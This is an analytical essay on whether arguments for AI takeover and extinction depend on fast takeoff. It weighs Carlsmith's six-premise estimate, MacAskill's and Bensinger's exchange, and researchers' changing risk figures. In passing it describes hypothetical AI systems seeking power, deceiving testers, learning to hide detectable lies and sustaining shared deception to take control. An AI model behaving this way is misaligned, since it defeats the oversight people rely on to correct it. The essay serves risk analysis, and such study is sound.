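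Barnett and colleagues make the same point about genetic engineering. If people made each generation more intelligent than the last, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone who wasn't enhanced. But it would be strange to say society had only one try at making this safe, because people would have many generations to notice problems. Barnett and colleagues think AI has already followed this pattern, and that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI fixed problems that appeared in use.

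The best reply is that Microsoft behaves as it does partly because it would lose a fight with the government. If a court fines it, it pays or appeals, but that is little evidence of what it would do if it had more soldiers than every state combined. Microsoft also depends on employees, many of whom would refuse to help it seize power, and a company run by AI systems might lack that check. People can lose power gradually and still reach a point where they can't take it back, even if nobody can say exactly when.

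The Microsoft example is good evidence that people will have a chance to learn, but much weaker evidence that they can test what they have learned where it matters most. It would be stronger if institutions and other AI systems kept any AI system from becoming able to defeat everyone else, because then there would be no critical try. But Barnett and colleagues compare AI to people who do eventually gain that ability, so their argument also depends on the lessons carrying over.

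A gradual takeoff could also produce many AI systems instead of one. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on there being only one, and the supplement refers to any collection of AI systems that could seize control. According to the supplement, the future goes badly unless some part of that collection cares deeply about happy, healthy and free people. If each system has a 10% chance of caring, and the systems are independent, the chance that at least one of ten cares is about 65%. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that the chance for each is near zero, and that systems trained in similar ways would fail together. And even if one system in ten did care, it might have little influence. Still, the idea of "one try" is clear when a single laboratory switches on a single machine, but harder to apply when many companies release many systems over several years.

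### MacAskill's ladder

MacAskill made a related criticism in a short review, which Bensinger quotes in his reply. MacAskill thought the book skips the crucial period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. He would ask whether people can align a system slightly below human level, then whether they and that system can align a human-level one, and so on, rather than whether people can align a superintelligence directly. He called it misguided to argue that, because there is still a first try, gradual progress has little or no value.

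The ladder could have value even though it leaves a critical try, because much less would have to go right without practice. Suppose it has ten rungs, each with an independent 95% chance of success. If every rung has to work the first time, the chance of reaching the top is about 60%, as in Wimsatt's ten-step argument. If people can notice and repair any failure on the first seven rungs, only the last three have to work the first time, and the chance rises to about 86%.

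Bensinger answered that slower progress improves the odds only in the sense that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who would be more likely to make gold with ten years than with one, but still unlikely to succeed. These comparisons illustrate his view but don't support it, because they assume that slower progress would still probably end in disaster, which is the point in dispute.

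He had a better argument about the ladder itself, which was that an AI too weak to notice that its goals differ from its makers' is probably also too weak to solve alignment for them, and one strong enough to do both might not want to help. He also thought that current researchers mostly patch bad behaviour without finding its causes, and that if developers race ahead, people and weaker AI systems together will make basically no progress on alignment.

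If that is right, weaker AIs don't help people align stronger ones. But an AI may not need to understand its own goals to do useful research. Researchers can check some kinds of work, such as a mathematical proof, without trusting whoever produced it, so they might get a good deal of help from a system they didn't trust at all. It is uncertain how much of alignment research can be checked this way.

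MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He said he was not relaxed about AI, and gave 1% to 40% as an example of what he meant by a high but not extremely high risk of AI takeover. (Elsewhere he had given 1% to 10%, depending on the definition.) He also did not assume that progress would be slow. His best guess was that once AI could do all AI research, the field would make three to five years of progress in one year, and he gave a 10–20% chance to a much larger explosion. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that progress could become very fast, but disagrees with them about whether people could learn enough on the way.

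If present work is insufficient but not irrelevant, he then asked, how can the authors be so confident that it will remain insufficient even with extra time and help from human-level AI? A commenter asked in reply how anyone could be confident that it would be sufficient.

### Near-certain or too likely

Both questions are fair, because MacAskill's challenges the view that extinction is nearly certain and the commenter's challenges the view that the risk is small enough to accept.

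Suppose takeoff is gradual and somebody will eventually build a system that could take over. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the lessons from weaker systems carry over, and 95% if they don't. (These figures are only for illustration.) The total risk then depends on how likely the transfer premise is to be true:

| Chance that the lessons carry over | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
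| 99% | About 6% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 5% | About 90% |

To put the risk above 90%, someone has to be about 94% sure that the lessons won't carry over. But someone who is 80% sure that they will carry over should still put the risk at 23%, and most people would refuse to board a plane with a far smaller chance of crashing. So even if progress is gradual, it is fairly easy to conclude that the chance of catastrophe is unacceptably high. That conclusion requires the first four steps of the book's argument, or something close to them, and a reasonable doubt that the lessons will carry over.

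Yudkowsky and Soares can be nearly certain of extinction only if transfer almost certainly fails, and their reasons don't seem strong enough to show that. In the supplement's passage about Bob, they also write that scientists' theories about complicated systems "often don't go well on the first try" in a fundamentally new environment. "Often" justifies serious alarm, but not near-certainty. They add that AI researchers lack the robust tools and strong theories that engineers have used when they did succeed on the first try. That may be true today, but a gradual takeoff would give researchers more time to develop them. To stay nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that the extra time wouldn't be enough.

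Their answer about slow progress is also milder than the book's title. They call the outcome "very likely" catastrophic and say that the future would go poorly for us. They may still mean extinction, since step 4 gives a superintelligence a reason to remove people. But that answer describes power passing to AI, and getting from there to everyone's death requires the rest of the book's argument. *Book Review*, a largely favourable response to the book, proposes adding "probably" before "dies".

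The two conclusions can support different policies. The book recommends a global halt, which is about the only thing worth attempting if extinction is nearly certain. MacAskill prefers many smaller measures that each reduce the risk a little. But Wildeford's list ends with a fallback for readers who aren't fully convinced: governments should at least make sure they could pause AI development later. That advice depends only on the weaker conclusion, and MacAskill agreed that being able to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

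## Which premise carries the conclusion when no takeoff speed is assumed?

Yudkowsky and Soares can drop the assumption of fast takeoff only if they are nearly certain that lessons from weaker AI won't be enough. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more modest case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He assumed nothing about takeoff and estimated the risk at about 5%. He split his argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so readers can check whether speed still matters to any of them.

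### The six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. A program that designs proteins better than any chemist but makes no plans is not an APS system.

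Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous harm, say more than a trillion dollars' worth between them (65%).
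5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

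His reasons for the middle premises matter most here. On premise 3, he thought that developers who use methods like today's select systems for their behavior, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But he also thought that selecting hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. On premise 4, he expected smaller failures to come first, and companies to have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less harm than everybody losing power.

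In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen above 10%. The note includes no reason for the change and no new figures for the premises. Expecting APS systems sooner would hardly explain it, because even certainty about premise 1 brings the total only to about 8%. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% would be enough, bringing the total to nearly 12%. He had always called the number unstable, and when he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

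### Where speed comes back in

Carlsmith says that serious risks can arise without any of the things he lists as meanings of a dramatic takeoff, including speed, discontinuity and one group getting far ahead. But he also says that very rapid progress is one of the main reasons people could fail to correct AI, since they would have less experience of failures. He was less confident in premise 5 particularly for slower takeoffs. So speed affects the probabilities of at least three premises, although it isn't a premise itself.

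To see how much this could matter, suppose takeoff is slow enough for early failures to serve as useful warnings, and that this halves premises 4 and 5. For the opposite case we can't double a probability of 65%, so suppose instead that a lack of time halves the chance that each premise is *false*. The table also shows what happens if premise 3 moves in the same way. (The adjustments are illustrative, and the other premises keep Carlsmith's figures.)

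| Case | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith in 2021 | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Useful warnings | 40% | 32.5% | 20% | 1.3% |
| Useful warnings, and alignment is easier | 20% | 32.5% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Little time to correct anything | 40% | 82.5% | 70% | 11% |
| Little time, and alignment is harder | 70% | 82.5% | 70% | 20% |

An argument that lists no premise about takeoff speed may still depend on it. Carlsmith's 5% is an average over fast and slow takeoffs, since he didn't assume either. If he gave fast takeoff a probability of about 38%, the slow case at 1.3% and the fast case at 11% would average out at 5.1%, and about five-sixths of that total would come from the fast case. He published no such breakdown, and his real one may be quite different.

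How useful warnings would really be is a separate question, and Carlsmith was doubtful. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so the failures might stop before anyone has solved the problem. Less cautious developers might also carry on regardless. He compared this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, and the problem was still getting worse in 2021. (One reviewer of the report replied that far more people are in a position to emit carbon than will be in a position to build APS systems.)

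None of these doubts depends on a fast takeoff. Someone who shares them might think that warnings lower the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 by only a tenth each, which would leave the overall probability at about 4.2%.

### How other people scored the premises

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers, including Kokotajlo, the philosopher David Thorstad and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, to score the premises. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They worked alone at first and then as a team. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their final medians, from May 2023.

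| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 25% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% |
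| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Total, as stated | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Among the premises about keeping AI under control, the reviewers' scores varied most, in proportion, on premise 3, from 0.1% to 80% or more, and premise 5, from well under 1% to 95%. Thorstad scored both very low because he doubted that AI systems would have reasons to seek power or that people would permanently lose power. An anonymous computer scientist also put premise 5 far below 1%. Scores on premise 1 varied widely too, from 10% to over 99%, but that disagreement is about dates and doesn't affect what APS systems would do once they existed.

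The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises would all hold. They were less worried than he was about what happens after somebody deploys a badly aligned system, especially about premise 5, where his figure was eight times theirs. They also doubted premise 6, which Carlsmith considered more a question of ethics than of forecasting. If catastrophe means people permanently losing control of the future, premise 5 already describes one, and its probability is 5.4% by Carlsmith's estimates and about 0.5% by the superforecasters'.

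Two reviewers reintroduced takeoff themselves. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct failures fairly easily unless AI improved itself explosively or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. Soares, whose total was above 77%, thought there was only a narrow band of ability in which an AI could do great damage but people could still stop it. People would get hardly any warning if AI crossed that band in a week, but might get plenty if it took five years. Soares expected people to respond badly even with warning, so a slow takeoff would probably reassure him less than it would Aschenbrenner.

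### What a sudden gain in power would settle

Carlsmith considered his analysis closest to Richard Ngo's in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which he cites for the "second species argument". According to this argument, people control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because people are more intelligent, so people should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. The argument has no premise about speed. Carlsmith found it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI they build.

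In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts the first step, arguing that human power comes mostly from sharing and storing knowledge, and from coordination. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So an AI somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to build better weapons than a whole society can. Grace grants that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and working together, so needing to do both may only slow them down.

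She breaks the case for catastrophe into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and they will be able to take control. The third claim allows for AI either destroying humanity rapidly or gradually accumulating power. Several of the gaps she finds in the argument are much wider in the gradual version.

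One gap is how much thinking AI does in total. If all AI systems together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. A sudden takeoff would jump from the first situation to the second. In a gradual takeoff, AI might do a small share of the world's thinking for decades, mostly on tasks people set, giving people long practice at dealing with its attempts to gain power.

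Another gap is that people have AI too. Grace notes that an independent AI artist would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities, independent AI systems may never be far ahead at the tasks that matter. Employers might also prefer a person with good tools, because they can't check an AI system's goals. And if a company pays for an AI system's work, the money probably goes to the system's owner rather than to the system.

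Other gaps in the argument would remain at any takeoff speed. Grace observes that image generators learn what human faces look like so well that they almost never leave out the nose, and suggests that AI might learn human values about as accurately. She accepts that this wouldn't help if training produced a system that only pretended to share those values. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but can't see how anybody would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

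### Does multiplying six numbers understate the risk?

Estimates like Carlsmith's face a well-known objection, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they don't change their minds enough when they try to. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages. For example, six stages at 60% each give about 5%, and twelve give about 0.2%.

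One of Yudkowsky's examples was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver considered the later stages, he still pictured the weak candidate he had started with. But a Trump who had survived the early stages would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. Likewise, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, then people have been handling AI badly, and the next premise is more likely to be true in that situation than it seems now.

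Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. More than a third of that confidence, however, comes from the 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by then, not from people's ability to control AI.

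Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky also criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and had wanted the answer to be high. He thought that breaking a forecast into steps makes people think each one through and helps them avoid the overconfidence that often spoils plans. He also noted that people regularly estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total directly.

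Carlsmith redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance because, as he admitted, he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. In the discussion of his draft, he also pointed out that treating a claim as a single unit can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true.

The reviewers' scores provide a rough check on the size of the bias. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he put the total at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the total was 1%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, though the second may be partly due to using medians. Suppose three people score two premises. One gives 100% and 20%, another gives 20% and 100%, and the third gives 20% for both. The medians multiply to 4%, but two of the three people would put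 the total at 20%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Soares's argument that survival has several requirements is open to a version of this. If survival has six requirements and we give each a 60% chance, we get a 95% chance of disaster. The same habit of choosing middling probabilities gave us 5% when we listed the requirements for disaster. So the multiple-stage fallacy is a good reason to distrust Carlsmith's 5%, but it isn't a reason to prefer a list of requirements for survival. Speed also still matters, since someone who raises the probability of every premise has to ask how much warning time should lower the later ones again.

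### Premises 3 and 5

The argument multiplies the probabilities of its premises, so halving any one of them halves the total. But the premises differ in how much support they keep when takeoff is slow. Premises 1 and 2, that people can build APS systems and will want to, require no particular speed. Premise 6 is mostly about what we value. Whether the argument holds without a fast takeoff therefore depends mostly on premises 3 to 5.

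Premise 3 has considerable support of its own. Developers have trouble choosing a system's objectives whether they have a month or a decade, though a decade gives them longer to learn how. The step from having the wrong objectives to seeking power is weaker. Some researchers have tried to support it with mathematical theorems, but Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much those theorems establish. Grace makes a simpler objection. Taking over the universe would help her find romance, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. It would take an AI less effort, but nobody knows how much less.

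Premise 5 loses the most support without a fast takeoff, because it almost follows from the speed. Carlsmith's replacement reasons are that fixes may be superficial, that careful developers may fall behind careless ones, and that systems which have behaved well for years may stop once misbehaving is to their advantage. These reasons are legitimate and don't depend on speed, but they show only that correction *could* fail. He also argues that it might succeed, since serious accidents could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban, and people have already held back from cloning humans and, after a few bad accidents, from building nuclear power stations.

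Premise 5 also depends the most on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over. If we keep Carlsmith's other figures and use the superforecasters' 5% for premise 5, the total is about 0.6%. With Kokotajlo's 95%, it is about 12%. This roughly twentyfold difference comes from disagreement about how well people would correct AI that had already started to go wrong. But even if premise 5 were certain, the total would be only about 13%. To conclude that catastrophe is *likely*, someone has to raise several of Carlsmith's probabilities, as Kokotajlo did, and justify each increase.

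## Did people who changed their minds about takeoff change their estimates?

If nothing could change the conclusion that AI will probably end in catastrophe, people who stopped expecting a fast takeoff should have kept the same risk estimates. The best evidence would come from someone who estimated the risk before and after changing their mind about takeoff, using the same definition both times. None of the researchers below did exactly that, but several have said how they connect takeoff to risk, and most of those treat gradual progress as a reason to worry less.

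### The optimism interviews

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five people who were fairly hopeful that AI would turn out safe: Christiano, Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and two AI safety researchers, Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah. Bergal (2020) reports in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity. Shah was hopeful mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up, a reason Gleave and Christiano also mentioned.

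Bergal thought this was a large part of the disagreement with MIRI. She had the impression that researchers there expected human-level AI to arrive quickly, perhaps abruptly, and developers to patch over problems and redeploy the system. So gradual progress is reassuring only if people use the time well. Gleave himself had doubts that they would, because he thought AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results and cared much less about reliability than aircraft engineers do.

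According to AI Impacts, Christiano was also counting on several "saving throws", a role-playing game term for a last chance to escape harm. Misalignment might turn out not to be a problem, a modest effort might fix it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems, and any one of these would be enough. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) adds that Christiano saw no good evidence yet for confident pessimism, and that people who weren't worried in 2019 might become worried as AI approached human level. A slow takeoff helps with some of this, but misalignment could turn out to be easy to avoid at any speed.

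AI Impacts chose these people because they were optimistic, so the interviews can't show how many researchers who expected gradual progress were also optimistic. But some interviewees cited gradual progress as a reason for optimism before anyone was asking whether the conclusion about catastrophe could change.

Hanson said that over time more people had distanced themselves from the fast scenario, but that he had not heard as many "substitute rationales" for working on the problem early. This is roughly what we would expect if people had reached their conclusion before finding arguments for it. But Hanson was talking about reasons to do the work, and people can keep working on a risk after lowering their estimate of it if the new estimate is still high enough to justify the work.

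Around the same time, a commenter in an online discussion claimed that researchers had grown more optimistic since Bostrom's book, as more of them accepted continuous takeoff. His evidence was thin. He cited the AI Impacts interviews and a chart of opinion at the Future of Humanity Institute from around when the book came out, in which most people already looked fairly optimistic.

When someone questioned him, he regretted using the word "optimism". He meant that he doubted the traditional accounts of how AI would cause a catastrophe. He still expected competition and gradual drift to give future civilisation values quite different from his own. So he had become less confident of the old conclusion, but he still held a vaguer one that is hard to compare with it.

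A rough estimate from before the change comes from a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In 2017, after private correspondence, the commenter guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Nobody seems to have asked the same people the same question in 2020, so the claim that the field became more optimistic rests mostly on impressions.

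### What Shah would think if takeoff were sudden

Shah was the clearest about how much takeoff mattered to him. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he guessed there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. His estimate assumed no extra effort by longtermists, who prioritize the distant future, and he had not yet adjusted it for other researchers' views.

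His most important reason was that gradual progress lets people correct AI systems while they are in use. He also expected the systems to fail in small ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, and he found it strange to suppose that an AI would fatally deceive people before anyone had caught an earlier one doing so. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff were discontinuous, but he was far less sure of this figure than of the others because he found such a world confusing.

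If he put the total risk at 10% and the risk after a discontinuous takeoff at 70%, he can't have given that kind of takeoff more than about a 14% chance, because 0.14 × 0.7 is already about 0.10. If he gave it 10%, it would account for seven of the ten percentage points of total risk, and the risk in a gradual takeoff would be 0.03/0.9, or about 3%.

So his estimate would have risen sevenfold if he had become certain of a sudden takeoff, which means his conclusion depended on his premise about takeoff. But he was describing what he would believe in a situation he didn't expect, and this weakens the evidence because it is easier than changing a published estimate.

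Shah's example of people correcting AI was fairness research. Researchers noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, and much work on the problem followed. Developers kept the systems in use meanwhile, which Shah thought was right because the systems did more good than harm. A pessimist could use the same example to argue that developers will notice a fault and deploy the system anyway. The speed of takeoff doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about how people behave when they have time.

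By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He had given the 90% figure as a doctoral student, so he was already optimistic before he took the job. Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, says Shah considers catastrophic misalignment "plausible but unlikely". That could mean 3% or 20%, so we can't tell whether his estimate changed.

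The order of his reasons did change. In the transcript from 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, Shah's first reason is that there is no compelling argument that misalignment happens by default. For example, he expects developers to train AI on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, which would more naturally teach it to cheat for a quick reward than to plan a takeover over many years. His old point, that people will see many of the problems in advance, now comes second. He also grants the transfer premise, that safety methods will have to keep working when AI first becomes able to take over.

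### Why Christiano's estimates are hard to compare

Christiano has published more figures than most people, and at first sight his estimate rose sharply. In 2019 he said that failing to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the figures he gave in 2023:

- AI takes over: 22%
- Most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete: 20%
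- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years: 46%

The 46% includes the 22% for takeover and another 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war. That leaves 15% for everything else that could permanently spoil the future, including society somehow going crazy.

The 10% measured only the value lost to misalignment, so the 22% chance of takeover is a closer match than the 46%. Comparing the 10% with the 46% makes him seem almost five times as worried as before. Even the 10% and the 22% could reflect the same view. If a takeover lost a little under half of the future's value on average, a 22% chance of one would make the future about 10% worse.

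The estimates also depend on how much people do to reduce the risk. Christiano gave 22% assuming realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. Of that, 15 percentage points are for AI systems that people build themselves, and he thought this part would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort. Shah gave 10% assuming no additional work by longtermists, so his estimate isn't directly comparable with Christiano's numbers.

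Christiano had expected a slow takeoff since at least 2018, so his figures couldn't show whether people change their estimates when they stop expecting a fast one. But they do show how hard such a change would be to detect. He said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything. In the worked example, a reasonable response to years of gradual progress was to lower the estimate by six percentage points, which is too small a change to detect in estimates that vary by about thirty.

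### People who did change their minds

Shlegeris is the best example of someone who gave up a premise and lost confidence in the conclusion. In 2025 he recalled that about five years earlier, right before he began changing his mind about takeoff speeds, he was still making the similar-world argument. That argument relies on a fast takeoff. He now thinks the years before superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk, and he says this is the core of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely an AI takeover is.

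He didn't give a figure for either date, so we know which way he moved but not how far. He also kept much of his concern, partly because people might deliberately or accidentally hand control to systems much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares describe. We would expect this from someone who had several reasons to worry and lost one of them.

When Kokotajlo withdrew his 2019 argument about a hoarded lead, he changed his mind about how the disaster would happen. In 2019 he had given a 30% chance that some project would be *able* to take over. Later, in his review of Carlsmith, he gave a 65% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Because these estimates are for different events, we can't use them to work out how withdrawing the argument affected his overall estimate.

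Yudkowsky seems most like someone whose conclusion can't change. He seemed close to certain of disaster both in 2021, when he expected an abrupt end, and in 2025, when he and Soares said that the path didn't matter. But he never announced that he had stopped expecting fast takeoff. He only denied that his conclusion depends on it, so his case doesn't show whether changing his mind about takeoff would change his estimate.

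The table gives the statements with the clearest dates.

| Person and date | View of takeoff | Estimate | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | Probably gradual | About 10% for extinction by AI working against people, without extra longtermist effort | People can correct systems as problems appear |
| Shah, 2025 | Gradual, over several years | Catastrophic misalignment is unlikely; no figure | No argument makes it the default, and many problems will show early |
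| Christiano, 2019 | Slow | Failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse | Several separate ways to avoid disaster |
| Christiano, 2023 | No change stated | 22% for AI takeover; 46% for irreversibly messing up the future | Best guesses that vary from day to day |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Assumes none | 5%, then above 10%, for existential catastrophe by 2070 | None for the increase |
| Soares, 2022 | Little time between harmless and unstoppable AI | Above 90% for ruin within our lifetimes | Survival has many requirements |
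| Barnett, 2024 | Gradual | Below 20% for extinction this century | Finds the arguments for doom informal and weak |
| Shlegeris, 2025 | Changed his mind from about 2020 | No figure; could support the claim that survival is "pretty unclear" | More chances to reduce the risk on the way |

People who expect a gradual takeoff mostly give lower estimates here, but that is weak evidence that their views on takeoff caused the difference. Barnett and Soares, for example, disagree about nearly every step in the argument, including how hard it is to give an AI the right aims. Changes in one person's views over time are better evidence, but only Shlegeris reports that he changed his mind about takeoff and became less confident, and he connects the two.

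### When people came to expect faster progress

Conversely, anyone who worried less because they expected a slow takeoff should worry more if they come to expect a fast one. By 2025 some of the less pessimistic researchers expected AI to automate AI research and speed up its own development. MacAskill was one of them, but he gave his range of 1% to 40% without an earlier figure for comparison.

Shah also came to think an intelligence explosion is likely eventually. As Wiblin summarizes his view, most AI is still a tool that makes researchers more productive, like the design software that replaced drawing computer chips by hand. That software was a huge improvement but didn't cause explosive growth. An explosion would need AI that works as an additional population of researchers. Shah expects the first such systems to be expensive and inefficient, so he thinks a full explosion would come several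 years after them.

He would presumably say that his 2019 figure of 70% was for a discontinuity, and that he expects progress to stay smooth relative to the labour and computing power that go into it, even if those inputs grow very quickly. That would explain how he can think an intelligence explosion is likely without thinking the same of doom.

He was already making this distinction in 2019, so he didn't invent it in 2025 to protect his optimism. Bergal quotes him saying that year that a slow takeoff was "not necessarily slow in calendar time". He would have been worried then if AI stayed at twice human ability for a few months until somebody suddenly deployed a system at ten thousand times human ability.

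But his optimism depends on the explosion taking years as well as on its being smooth. His main reason in 2019 was that people would correct AI as it improved, and they need calendar time for that. If AI went from twice human ability to three times and then four times within three weeks, there would be no jump, but people would still have hardly any time to study each system. So if he came to expect an explosion lasting a few months, his estimate of the risk should rise.

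He does think speed makes governance harder. He expects AI to accelerate safety research about as much as it accelerates other AI research, provided companies are willing to devote the computing power to it. He doesn't expect the same for governance, partly because the people who work on it may be less willing to use AI. He considers this serious enough that speeding up governance is one of two things he would work on if he had to change careers. He doesn't say how much the danger from speed adds to his estimate.

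In July 2021, Aschenbrenner wrote that his estimate, then about 0.5%, could change substantially with research into the likelihood of explosive self-improvement and long-lasting shared deception. In 2024, he argued publicly that automated research might compress a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. Having him score Carlsmith's six premises again would be a nearly ideal test, because the rest of the argument would stay the same.

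Less prominent people have reported changes too, but their reasons are mixed. One forum user, replying to *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, had lowered their estimate and also thought slow takeoff was looking likelier. They said they lowered the estimate because the public had begun to take the danger seriously. They connected slow takeoff instead with greater concern about cyberattacks and about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

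Another forum user explains in *My P(doom) is 17.42%* how their estimate rose from 3.38% in about a year. They had originally multiplied out their answers to eleven questions and got about 37.5%, which felt far too high, so they reduced it elevenfold to allow for bias and other factors. Some of their answers later changed, which accounts for part of the rise. But if they had only halved the 37.5% at the start, they would have got about 19%. We can learn little about takeoff from an estimate that depends so much on a correction for bias.

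### What surveys can show

A survey could in principle provide thousands of cases instead of these few. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about both an intelligence explosion and extinction, but its headline results present the answers to each question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute has mostly asked experts and superforecasters when AI will reach some milestone or how likely a disaster is by some date. The superforecasters who scored Carlsmith's argument answered questions about six premises, none of which is about takeoff speed.

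When a survey reports its takeoff and catastrophe results separately, we can't tell whether the people who expect a fast takeoff are the ones who consider catastrophe more likely. Suppose 50 of 100 respondents expect a fast takeoff, and 50 put the probability of catastrophe at 20% while the other 50 put it at 2%. The published totals would be the same whether the 50 who answered 20% included everyone who expects a fast takeoff or none of them.

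Matching each person's answers would help, though a gloomy person might give high answers to both questions for unrelated reasons. A better survey would ask everybody how likely catastrophe is if takeoff lasts six months, and how likely if it lasts ten years. AI Impacts learned roughly this from Shah. If most people gave nearly the same answer to both, speed would matter little to them, and we could then ask whether it had mattered to them in 2014.

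### Arrival dates and missing people

Even good before-and-after figures would be hard to interpret, because people tend to change their minds about several things at once. In one online exchange, a commenter told another researcher that if he raised his estimate of the chance of an AI-driven transformation by 2030 from 15% to 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings and a significantly higher chance of catastrophe. If he agreed and raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by twenty points, we couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to takeoff speed and how much to having less time before takeoff started.

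The record also leaves out people who stopped worrying. Someone who decides that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe has little reason to stay in the field and publish a new estimate every few years. Many others never enter the field because they find the first arguments they read unconvincing. The people with long public records are therefore mostly those who continued to think the danger was serious.

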